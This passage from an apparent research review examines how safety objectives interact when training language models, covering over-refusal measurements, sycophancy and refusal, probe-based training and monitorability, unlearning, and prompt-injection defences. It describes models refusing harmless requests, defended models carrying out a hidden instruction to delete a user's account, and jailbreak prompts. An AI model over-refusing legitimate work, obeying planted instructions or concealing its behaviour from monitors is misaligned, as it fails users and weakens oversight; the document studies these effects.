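The KL penalty helped with three rewards and hurt with one, but responses became much shorter under all four. Without a KL penalty, GRPO with real test results reached 15.4% with responses of about 5,300 tokens, so replacing the reward helped more than restraining the policy. The first row overstates the penalty's benefit, because the run with the penalty ended at step 80 and the run without it at step 200. Run length may also explain the difference in response length. Jin and colleagues report that responses at step 100 without the penalty were only about 730 to 1,050 tokens long for all four rewards.

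None of these comparisons varied both coefficients together. The Slocum, Zhang and Huang teams each varied the entropy coefficient, while Jin and colleagues varied the KL coefficient separately from their other settings. Measuring the interaction requires at least four runs, combining each of two values of α with each of two values of β. In the earlier two-response example, entropy bonuses would appear to suppress the better response in a sweep of α at β = 0.05, but to promote it in the same sweep at β = 0.2.

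## How safety objectives affect one another

Most of the experiments so far used rewards that are easy to check, such as correct answers and short responses. Developers of assistants also want a model to refuse harmful requests, help with harmless ones, tell the truth, resist sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and keep its ability to reason. Few researchers have combined objectives for several of these behaviours in one loss and varied the weights. GAPO and RACO did so for helpfulness and harmlessness. Many other studies train one behaviour and only measure the others, and some only compare models that are already trained.

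### Objectives left out of the loss

If researchers measure an objective but don't train on it, its weight in the loss is zero, and any gradient conflict with the trained objective makes it worse. If both objectives are in the loss, only a severe conflict makes either one worse. In the earlier example of a mild conflict, with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), training on the second loss alone raises the first at a rate of 0.5, while training on the equally weighted sum lowers it at the same rate. Researchers who trained on only one of these objectives would see damage to the other, even though both would improve if trained together. The same can happen when training in stages, because a later stage often leaves out the objectives of an earlier one. Damage to an objective that was left out of the loss is therefore weaker evidence of a severe conflict than a trade-off under joint training.

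### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. If safety training could only make a model more cautious about everything, safer models would also refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 finished open models. The table gives the results for five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

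| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two rates were practically uncorrelated across all 21 models (correlation −0.03). Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, and Llama did better than Airavata.

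*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier study that found nearly the opposite, a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 frontier models. Both results could be right. If every frontier developer has already removed the avoidable mistakes, the remaining differences between their models mostly reflect how cautious each developer chose to be, and the trade-off is easy to see. The 21 open models vary much more in quality, and a weak model can both answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Measurement error would also hide a correlation, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that the rate of unsafe answers depended heavily on which model judged them.

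Training checkpoints from a single model give a better idea of what would happen if its developer raised the weight on safety than comparisons between finished models can. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. One of them, OLMo-32B, has public checkpoints from successive training stages. Its refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as religious tolerance, rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 means matching the survey average exactly, the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 after SFT to 0.67 after DPO and stayed at 0.67 after reinforcement learning.

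The model therefore refused more often, but the answers it did give were no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options when they refused. Averaged over the models, these were slightly closer to the survey results (0.718) than the answers models gave when they did not refuse (0.690), which suggests that training had suppressed the answers without erasing the underlying knowledge.

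Each stage changed both the data and the loss, so we can't tell which caused the excess refusals. Some refusals may have been reasonable, since a model that declines to say how important family is in its life is arguably being honest. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions and almost no excess refusals, so they seem avoidable for a more capable model.

Over-refusal also depends on what counts as a harmless request. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. Standard tests leave out such requests because they involve breaking a rule, so a model could pass and still refuse many people with good reasons for asking.

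### Less sycophancy and refusal

The same tendency to please users might lead a model to praise a bad plan and to help with a harmful request. If so, reducing sycophancy would strengthen refusal without any training on refusals. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained the models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no refusal objective in the loss, and then measured refusal.

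Wang and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic answers in a way meant to reduce sycophancy. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same prompts. They then added that feature to the model's activity throughout training, so the weights had to change less to produce the sycophantic answers. When they stopped adding it after training, the model was less sycophantic than one trained on the same answers in the ordinary way.

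On the largest model, 35B-A3B, sycophancy was 62.0% (53.5 percentage points) lower than after ordinary training. Refusal of harmful requests was only 2.1% (1.7 points) higher, or about five more refusals out of 296 requests. On the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Adding the feature with the opposite sign made all three models more sycophantic but barely changed refusal. Random features sometimes improved refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the small gain on the largest model may have had little to do with sycophancy.

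The results changed when the user pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues repeated the 296 requests, adding a short ending that appealed to trust, praise or disappointment and urged the model to comply. The table shows changes in the refusal rate in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary sycophancy training, compared with base model | Adding the feature, compared with ordinary training | Net change from base model |
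|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 | +9.8 |
| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 | −10.8 |
| 35B-A3B | −27.7 | +26.4 | −1.3 |

Learning to flatter users weakened refusal under pressure in all three models, even though no comparison included training on harmful answers as a separate goal. Limiting the sycophancy reversed more than half of this drop in refusal in the 9B model and about 95% of it in the largest.

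One explanation is that the two behaviours overlap only on some prompts. A plain request for something harmful gives little indication of what would please the user, while an appeal to trust makes pleasing the user part of the request. An average over all prompts would obscure this difference, as it did with the cooking and weapons questions in the earlier example.

The recovery figures are probably optimistic, because they come from selected checkpoints and some of the training settings were exploratory. The 62.0% is also relative to a model deliberately made sycophantic, and sycophancy didn't always fall below the level of the original base model. A developer who adds a reward against sycophancy to an ordinary assistant could see a smaller effect on refusal under pressure, since that assistant has lost less of its tendency to refuse.

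### What replaces the penalised behaviour

A penalty on bad answers does not specify what the model should do instead. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The experiments targeted either harmfulness or dishonesty, then measured other changes in behaviour.

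Training against harmfulness reduced harmful answers, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. The models more often steered towards a harmless subject, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or produced disrupted text, which was especially common with Mistral. Models trained against dishonesty stayed coherent on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. They challenged false premises or admitted information that they had previously concealed.

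The difference may come from the alternatives available to the model. A truthful answer to a question is usually close to things the model already says fluently. Complying with a harmful request has no equally obvious alternative unless training supplies one, for example by adding refusals to the loss. Penalties can also fail to change the intended behavior. Google reported in October 2026 that an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning changed what the model wrote more than what it did.

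### Unlearning that spread

Supplying the missing alternative is one purpose of the combined loss in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024). Its method, Safe Unlearning, trains three objectives together:

L = αL_h + γL_r + L_g.

The first term lowers the probability of harmful responses, the second imitates refusals of the same requests, and the third imitates helpful answers to harmless ones. The unlearning term for a harmful response y_h is

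L_h = −log σ(−β log[π(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)]),

which is the DPO loss with the chosen response's part removed. Its gradient shrinks as the harmful response becomes rarer, so the other two terms gradually take over. Without the third term, the model could learn to refuse everything.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary conversations. They tested the models on 100 other harmful requests, using ten hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that were absent from the training data. The table shows the share of each model's answers that were harmful and the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that it refused.

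| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama-3.1, harmful answers | Llama-3.1, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 74.2% | 2.8% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| SFT on refusals | 27.3% | 5.6% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 7.7% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0.4% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
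| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 29.6% |

RMU and Circuit Breaker change the model's internal representation of harmful text instead of directly lowering the text's probability. Every method also included a loss term to preserve ordinary behaviour.

Training a model to unlearn some harmful responses with Safe Unlearning also almost eliminated harmful answers to requests that weren't in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models represented harmful responses in similar ways, in a cluster separate from harmless ones. Harmful responses also share steps and phrases, such as an eager opening line, so making one less likely can make others less likely too. General knowledge hardly suffered, and MMLU scores stayed within 1.6 points of the baseline under every method.

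The transfer had limits, as an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt still succeeded on 26% of the unseen requests for Mistral and 15% for Llama. Comparison with the baseline may also make the improvement look larger than it is, because training a released model on ordinary conversations can weaken its existing safety.

The over-refusal columns help explain the conflicting results from finished models. Within DPO, a smaller β reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal on both models, the trade-off developers expect. Across methods, the two rates were much less closely linked. Circuit Breaker did better than large-β DPO on both measures and both models, so at least some of DPO's over-refusal was avoidable. However, low rates of harmful answers and over-refusal don't guarantee a good response to a harmful request. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*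 compares its own disrupted text with the effect of Circuit Breaker, and a test that counts only harmful answers would treat such text as a success.

Zhang and colleagues note that adding harmless requests that sound risky to the training data can greatly reduce over-refusal. These examples give helpfulness some weight in the loss on the prompts where safety training is most likely to reduce it.

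### Reasoning after safety training

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for ability that a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as a negative value of

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. This is a failure in sense (b). A model with no tax by this definition could still reason worse than it would have after the same amount of training on reasoning alone, so the definition doesn't cover sense (a).

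When a model is trained for safety and reasoning in separate stages, the second stage can damage what the first one taught, whichever comes first. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work in which safety training disrupted the reasoning of models already trained to reason, and other work in which training on written reasoning severely weakened safety. We would expect both results if each new stage gives no weight to what the previous one taught, so they don't establish that safe models must reason worse.

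One proposed repair is to build safety examples that contain reasoning, using responses from an existing reasoning model, so that the new training stage more closely resembles the old one. Another is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. One of the reviewed studies found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. This is a little surprising if the aim is to preserve long reasoning, but shorter examples may change the model less.

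*SAVeR²* first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects safety problems of moderate difficulty, and finally trains on them with several checkable rewards. The selection step makes sense if the last step uses GRPO, because very easy and very hard problems often produce groups of responses with identical rewards, which give the model nothing to learn from.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting a model's capability and the robustness of its behaviour separately instead of merging them into one safety score. A merged score could hide a loss of reasoning ability behind a gain in safety. The most informative test of whether such a loss is avoidable would compare safety training alone with the same training plus a reasoning objective. If the second model kept its reasoning ability and was as safe as the first, the first model's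 loss would have been avoidable.

### A defence that weakened refusal

More surprisingly, safety training can make a model less safe. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. These defences train the model on pairs of harmless and malicious examples. Li and Zhao measured how the defended models handled attacks, harmless technical text and 97 multi-step tasks with software tools, none of which had its own term in the loss.

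| Model and defence | Attacks refused | Harmless text refused | Agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 82.7% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 79.6% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 12.8% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% | 14.4% |
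| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% | 1.0% |

Both older defences made Llama-3-8B refuse far fewer attacks and far more harmless text. Li and Zhao attribute this to the models learning to react to suspicious words. An attack that avoids those words gets through, while a harmless guide to bypassing certificate checks during software development triggers a refusal. This would explain why both kinds of error became more common, whereas a simple shift towards more or less caution would make one more common and the other less so.

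The agent results are consistent with a loss that protected tool use too little. Llama-3-8B produced a malformed first action in 69% of tasks when trained with StruQ, and refused to take a first action in 47% when trained with SecAlign. These failures occurred before the model had read any outside material. Li and Zhao argue that early failures leave the agent stuck repeating attempts. This matches the results for Mistral with SecAlign but not for Llama with StruQ, which failed at the first step in 77% of tasks yet still completed 80% of them.

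The evidence that defences reduce safety has weaknesses too. The 289 attacks were curated, and Li and Zhao's criteria include prompts that the undefended model refuses and the defended one carries out. If they chose prompts by that outcome, the comparison would favour the undefended model by design. The score also counts only refusals, so a model that ignored a hidden instruction and continued with the user's task would count as failing. The older defences did much worse than Meta SecAlign, which lost 11.6 points on attacks and completed nearly as many tasks as undefended Llama-3-8B. Meta SecAlign's false-refusal rates are too low to come from the 61 harmless texts used for the other models, so it must have had a different test. On Mistral, StruQ slightly improved the refusal of attacks. The results support the claim that a defence can reduce safety, but they don't show how often this happens.

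Li and Zhao's *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) draws the broader conclusion that training can teach a model only surface signs of harmful actions. In its example, a hidden request tells the model to delete a user's account as part of a supposed quality test. The undefended model refuses, while a defended one carries out such requests 78% of the time. A model can learn to recognise dangerous text, the paper argues, because the harm is in the text itself, but whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised and who gave the instruction, and the model's input doesn't contain this information. The paper proposes a separate program that checks each action against the permissions the user has granted.

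The claim that the input lacks the necessary information is weak. The undefended Llama model refused 82.7% of the curated attacks, so their wording must have contained useful evidence, and the model must have learned to use it in some earlier training. Developers can also state a user's permissions in the prompt. Even without that claim, there is a case for an external check, because it works however the model was trained and removes from the loss an objective that might have interfered with the others.

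### Predicting which defences clash

Wang and colleagues looked for a shared cause behind sycophancy and harmful compliance, and Zhang and colleagues proposed one for different kinds of harmful answers. Researchers studying older machine learning models, mostly classifiers, have tried to predict interactions from shared causes. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed defences for robustness, privacy and fairness. Their main candidates for shared causes are overfitting, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, and memorisation of individual training records. They also list factors that affect these two, such as model size and how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen data.

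The prediction rule compares the direction in which a defence changes some factor with the direction in which that factor changes a risk. If the defence increases the factor, and the risk grows with the factor, the defence should increase the risk. For example, adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist small malicious changes to its input, but it also widens the gap between how the classifier behaves on its training data and on new data. Attackers use that gap to find out whether a person's record was in the training set, so making the classifier more robust can reduce privacy. If different factors lead to conflicting predictions, an expert has to decide which factor matters most.

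Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions, and both held. They first predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's outputs, because the training makes outputs for different groups more alike. With ten input attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes the difference disappeared, as they had predicted. Their second prediction was that publishing explanations of a model's outputs would reveal the make-up of its training data, and attackers who used the explanations did better than chance in most settings. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose these cases because they already had the code. They also list several known interactions with too few shared factors for a confident prediction.

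*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure called Def\Con. When two defences are applied at different stages, Def\Con checks whether the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For example, some watermarks prove who owns a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen output, so a later defence that removes backdoors will also remove the watermark. When two defences are applied at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset, since this could overwrite the first.

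The procedure correctly predicted whether two defences were compatible for seven of eight pairs from earlier studies and 27 of 30 new pairs. Only the new pairs are an independent test, because the researchers had used earlier studies to design the procedure. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 81% on the new pairs and rose to 86% after better settings removed one of the conflicts. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible only if they act at different stages, scored 36%. This is a weak comparison, because always predicting compatibility would have scored 50%.

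Def\Con correctly identified all 22 compatible pairs but missed three of the eight conflicts. The five it caught all involved a watermark and a defence against backdoors, so they test essentially one mechanism. Two of the missed conflicts remained after tuning, so a developer who relied on Def\Con would have combined objectives that still interfered with each other. In one, fairness training probably shifted the boundary between classes that a method for identifying stolen models relied on. In the other, removing parameters to eliminate a backdoor probably removed ones that adversarial training needed. Objectives in a language model can interfere in a similar way, through parameters they share.

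The researchers also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, the closest equivalent to a combined loss. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten because each defence changes the whole model. For language models, the same rule would predict a conflict between every pair of objectives in a shared loss, including the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives that GAPO improved together.

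## Training objectives separately and combining the results

A developer can train on each objective separately and combine the results afterwards, instead of putting every objective into one loss. No objective can then outweigh another during an update. But the finished model still has to meet all of them, so the objectives may interfere with each other when the results are combined rather than during training.

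### One policy per reward

Combining exact specialist policies with the weighted geometric average described earlier gives the same policy as joint training that reaches its optimum, so mixing can't beat fully optimized joint training. Mixing may help when joint training doesn't reach its optimum, and it lets the developer change the weights later.

PRISM, the July 2026 method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trains a positive policy πₖ for each reward. It also trains one negative policy π₋ to produce responses that do badly on any of the rewards. The combined policy is

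π(y) ∝ Π πₖ(y)^αₖ / π₋(y)^γ, with Σαₖ − γ = 1.

The condition on the weights ensures that the reference model enters the product exactly once. Dividing by the negative policy, π₋, makes responses with high probability under that policy less likely. If π₋ makes one response four times as likely as another, then at the paper's setting of γ = 0.05, the division lowers the odds of the first response relative to the second by about 7%.

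To avoid running a full model for each policy, PRISM uses one network and gives each policy its own prefix, a short sequence of trainable vectors. At every token, the network processes all the prefixes in one batch. PRISM adds the resulting logits (the scores behind the token probabilities) with weights αₖ and −γ, samples one token, and appends it to every sequence in the batch. This mixture also generates the training responses. GRPO then computes a separate advantage for each reward and uses it to update that reward's policy.

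The policies are only partly separate. Every positive policy updates the shared network as well as its own prefix, so the rewards can still have conflicting gradients in the shared network. The negative policy updates only its own prefix, which keeps the shared network from learning bad responses.

The paper compares PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO on summed or multiplied rewards. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly and in the required format.

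| Model | ScienceQA, best baseline | ScienceQA, PRISM | GPQA, best baseline | GPQA, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 58.0% | 68.5% | 9.6% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3% | 76.4% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 84.1% | 27.5% | 28.6% |

PRISM's large lead on DeepSeek came mostly from format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81% of PRISM's responses had the right format, compared with 28% for the best baseline. PRISM's accuracy was 33.0%, against 30.8% for the baseline, and the standard error with 448 questions is about 2 points. The paper also reports an overall gain of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the gain calculated from its individual scores is about 2.6. On Qwen2.5-3B, every method lowered GPQA accuracy from its starting value of 33.9%, so all of them failed in sense (b). PRISM lost the least, ending at 31.9%.

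On tool calling, PRISM reached 53.5% accuracy and GDPO 52.1% under the benchmark's own scoring, but they were level under a stricter score. PRISM's correctness barely changed as the number of rewards rose from one to three, while GDPO's fell. PRISM also neared its final performance after about 3,000 steps, whereas the other methods needed more than the 6,000 steps they were given. Some of PRISM's lead may therefore reflect faster learning rather than a better final trade-off.

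Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one cut tool-calling accuracy to 52.6%, so the separation seems to help a little. Separating the policies further by having each generate its own training responses did not help, with accuracy at 52.5%.

### What goes wrong when policies mix token by token

PRISM's formula applies to whole responses, but PRISM combines the policies one token at a time. In the earlier example, where two policies agree on the first token and disagree afterwards, combining them token by token gave the second branch a probability of 5/8 instead of 1/2.

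The error comes from rescaling at each token. The decoder multiplies the policies' probabilities for each candidate token, then divides these products by their total, z, so that they sum to 1. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, z equals 1 where the policies agree and is smaller where they disagree. The correct probability of a response is proportional to its token-by-token probability times ρ, the product of the z values along the response. Token-by-token mixing leaves out ρ, so it too often produces responses on which the policies disagree. In the example, ρ is 1 on the first branch and 0.6 on the second.

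Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that samples another complete response and switches to it with probability min(1, ρ_new/ρ_old). One such comparison lowers the second branch's probability from 0.625 to 0.531. On school maths problems, using three candidates instead of one raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. Generating the three candidates in a batch increased latency by 16% to 20%, although the model wrote about three times as many tokens.

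A more accurate mixture doesn't always score higher. With specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction made responses slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings. This can happen because the product also reflects the KL penalty, and because real specialists are only approximately optimal. The number of candidates the correction needs can also grow exponentially with response length, which would be a serious problem for long reasoning.

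PRISM applies no such correction. The analysis by Kurennoy and colleagues assumes non-negative weights, so it doesn't directly cover the negative policy. PRISM may partly compensate by training on responses from the mixture, which could be why accuracy fell when each policy generated its own responses.

### Adding changes in parameters

A developer can also combine the models' parameters. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, start from an SFT model with parameters θ₀ and train it by DPO to prefer helpful responses. They then swap the chosen and rejected responses and train a second copy to prefer unhelpful ones. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, φ_help. They do the same for harmlessness and set

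θ = θ₀ + c₁φ_help + c₂φ_safe.

Changing the coefficients c₁ and c₂ takes seconds and needs no further training.

For one small gradient step, training on two objectives separately and adding the parameter changes gives the same result as training on the summed loss. The separate steps change the parameters by −η∇L₁ and −η∇L₂, which add up to the joint step −η∇(L₁ + L₂). Over longer runs the results differ, because each separate run computes its gradients without the other's parameter changes.

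Adding the changes from separate training can help or hurt, as the two-parameter examples from the start show. With losses (a − 1)² and (b − 1)², starting from zero, separate training moves a and b to 1, and adding the changes satisfies both objectives. With losses (a − 1)² and (a + 1)², starting from a = 3, separate training changes a by −2 and −4. Adding these gives a = −3, which raises the first loss from 4 to 16, whereas joint training would stop at a = 0 with both losses at 1. Averaging the two models would also give a = 0, but in the first example it would move both parameters only halfway to their targets. Neither adding nor averaging works in general, because the right choice depends on how much the changes overlap.

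The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o judged how often each model refused harmless questions. Reward soup averages the parameters of two models trained with PPO, one on the helpfulness reward and one on the harmlessness reward. BFPO and safety-first DPO each train one model on a single preference loss.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal rate | Training hours |
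|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 |
| Reward soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Safety-first DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 |

Preference vectors scored higher than both single-loss DPO methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did so on two other models as well. Compared with the PPO methods, they were somewhat less harmless but more helpful, with fewer needless refusals. Part of their advantage comes from the models trained on reversed preferences. Without these, the scores were 1.45 and 1.27, still above both DPO baselines. The changes from normal and reversed helpfulness training had a cosine of −0.71. If they were equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a change 1.85 times as long, so some of the gain may come from the larger change.

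Comparing reward soup with Safe RLHF gives a more controlled comparison of separate and joint training because both methods use PPO. Reward soup scored higher than Safe RLHF on both objectives with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but lower on both with Llama-3.2-3B. These are mostly single runs, so they don't establish a general advantage for either approach.

Liang and colleagues then added vectors for honesty and for psychologically supportive answers, which they call Psychocounsel. The honesty training rewarded models for recognising the limits of their knowledge. The table shows reward-model scores on Llama-3.2-3B.

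| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding the honesty vector to the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised honesty by 1.52 and lowered harmlessness by 0.22. It also raised helpfulness by 0.88, perhaps because the honesty pairs came from UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. When the counselling vector was already included, adding the honesty vector no longer improved helpfulness. Without the honesty vector, the counselling vector lowered honesty below the original model's score.

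With all four vectors, every score was better than the original model's, so the full set satisfies sense (b). But helpfulness and harmlessness were both lower than with only the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may still interfere with each other. There was no combined loss, so the interference must have come from how the parameter changes combined.

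Vectors from PPO worked less well. Llama-3.1-8B with these vectors scored higher on both reward models, at 2.47 and 5.93, but refused 70% of harmless questions. The vectors were also hard to reproduce. Helpfulness vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.999 for DPO.

### Training in stages

The most common way to separate objectives is to train on one after another, usually SFT and then DPO. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this gives a worse trade-off than training on both together. They measure how far a model is from minimising

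λL_DPO + (1 − λ)L_SFT.

For some datasets, a DPO stage followed by an equally long SFT stage provably leaves a gap between the combined loss and its minimum that does not disappear, however long the stages are. This holds for every weighting λ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes a simplified model in which training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed, bounded features.

Staged training can fail because the second stage gives the first objective no weight. In the shared-parameter example, training on (a − 1)² and then on (a + 1)² ends at a = −1, where the losses total 4. Joint training ends at a = 0, where they total 2. If each objective had its own parameters, the two stages would reach both optima. The theorem therefore shows that staged training can fail, but not how often it does.

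Fernando and colleagues' method ALRIGHT avoids the gap without computing both losses at once. For each update, it uses DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. The average update is the gradient of the weighted sum, so this is another case of setting weights through the data mix. Under the same assumptions, the gap shrinks towards zero in proportion to log T/√T after T updates. A variant, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever objective has the larger weighted distance from its own best loss.

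The experiments tested these methods on Llama-3-8B, using instructions for SFT and human preference pairs for DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the model's response above the one in the preference dataset. The staged runs divided training between SFT and DPO in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3.

| Training | λ = 0.25, or 3:1 | λ = 0.5, or 1:1 | λ = 0.75, or 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
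| Weighted sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Staged training did much worse at every setting. On MMLU, all four methods scored between 72% and 76% with no consistent order, so staging mainly reduced preference quality. ALRIGHT also trains on one objective at a time, which suggests that the damage comes from training too long on one before returning to the other. MAXRIGHT's results on the smaller Pythia-1B support this more directly. The model stayed near the chosen trade-off when MAXRIGHT compared the losses at every step, but swung back and forth between the objectives when it compared them only every 1,000 steps.

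Alternating between longer stages can repeatedly undo progress. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) split its SFT data and its DPO data into four parts each and alternated between SFT and DPO parts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
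| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each later SFT stage erased the gain from the previous DPO stage. DPO recovered the gain in the second and third rounds but, for unclear reasons, not in the fourth. AlpacaEval measures the kind of quality that DPO trains, so we can't tell from these results whether DPO also undid what SFT had taught.

The learning rates may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues give 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO as the most common choices, which makes the SFT rate 40 times higher. If the alternating runs used similar rates, each SFT stage could have moved the model much further than the DPO stage before it. In a separate experiment with one SFT stage followed by one DPO stage, lowering the SFT rate to 10⁻⁶ raised Mistral-7B's final win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%.

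Wang and colleagues also tried a single loss, L_SFT + λL_DPO, and doubled or halved λ during training depending on how accurately the model ranked the preference pairs. Unlike Fernando and colleagues, they report poor results at every setting. The abrupt changes in λ could have destabilised training, and the two studies also used different data. A joint loss can fail if its terms are badly weighted, as can DPO with an added SFT term.

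Training in stages does little harm when both stages train the model to do the same thing. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. SFT trained the model to produce the correct label, and DPO trained it to prefer that label to the wrong one. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT alone, 89.5% with DPO alone, 89.8% with DPO after a short SFT stage, and 90.1% with DPO after a long one. These were single runs, so the differences mean little.

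### When the order of changes matters

Developers also change finished models outside ordinary training stages. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) studies 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention: editing particular facts, unlearning hazardous knowledge, and compressing the model. These interventions are not terms in a loss, but like a later training stage, each can be applied without accounting for what an earlier one achieved.

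They applied each pair in both orders and measured how much the results differed. The table shows this difference for the success of fact edits on Llama-3-8B. A value of 0 means the order made no difference, and 1 is the largest possible effect. Fine-tuning and LoRA make the edits by further training, but LoRA trains only small added matrices. MEMIT is a specialised editing method. AWQ and GPTQ compress the model by storing its parameters with fewer bits.

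| Combined with | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ compression | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPTQ compression | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Gradient-difference unlearning | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| RMU unlearning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

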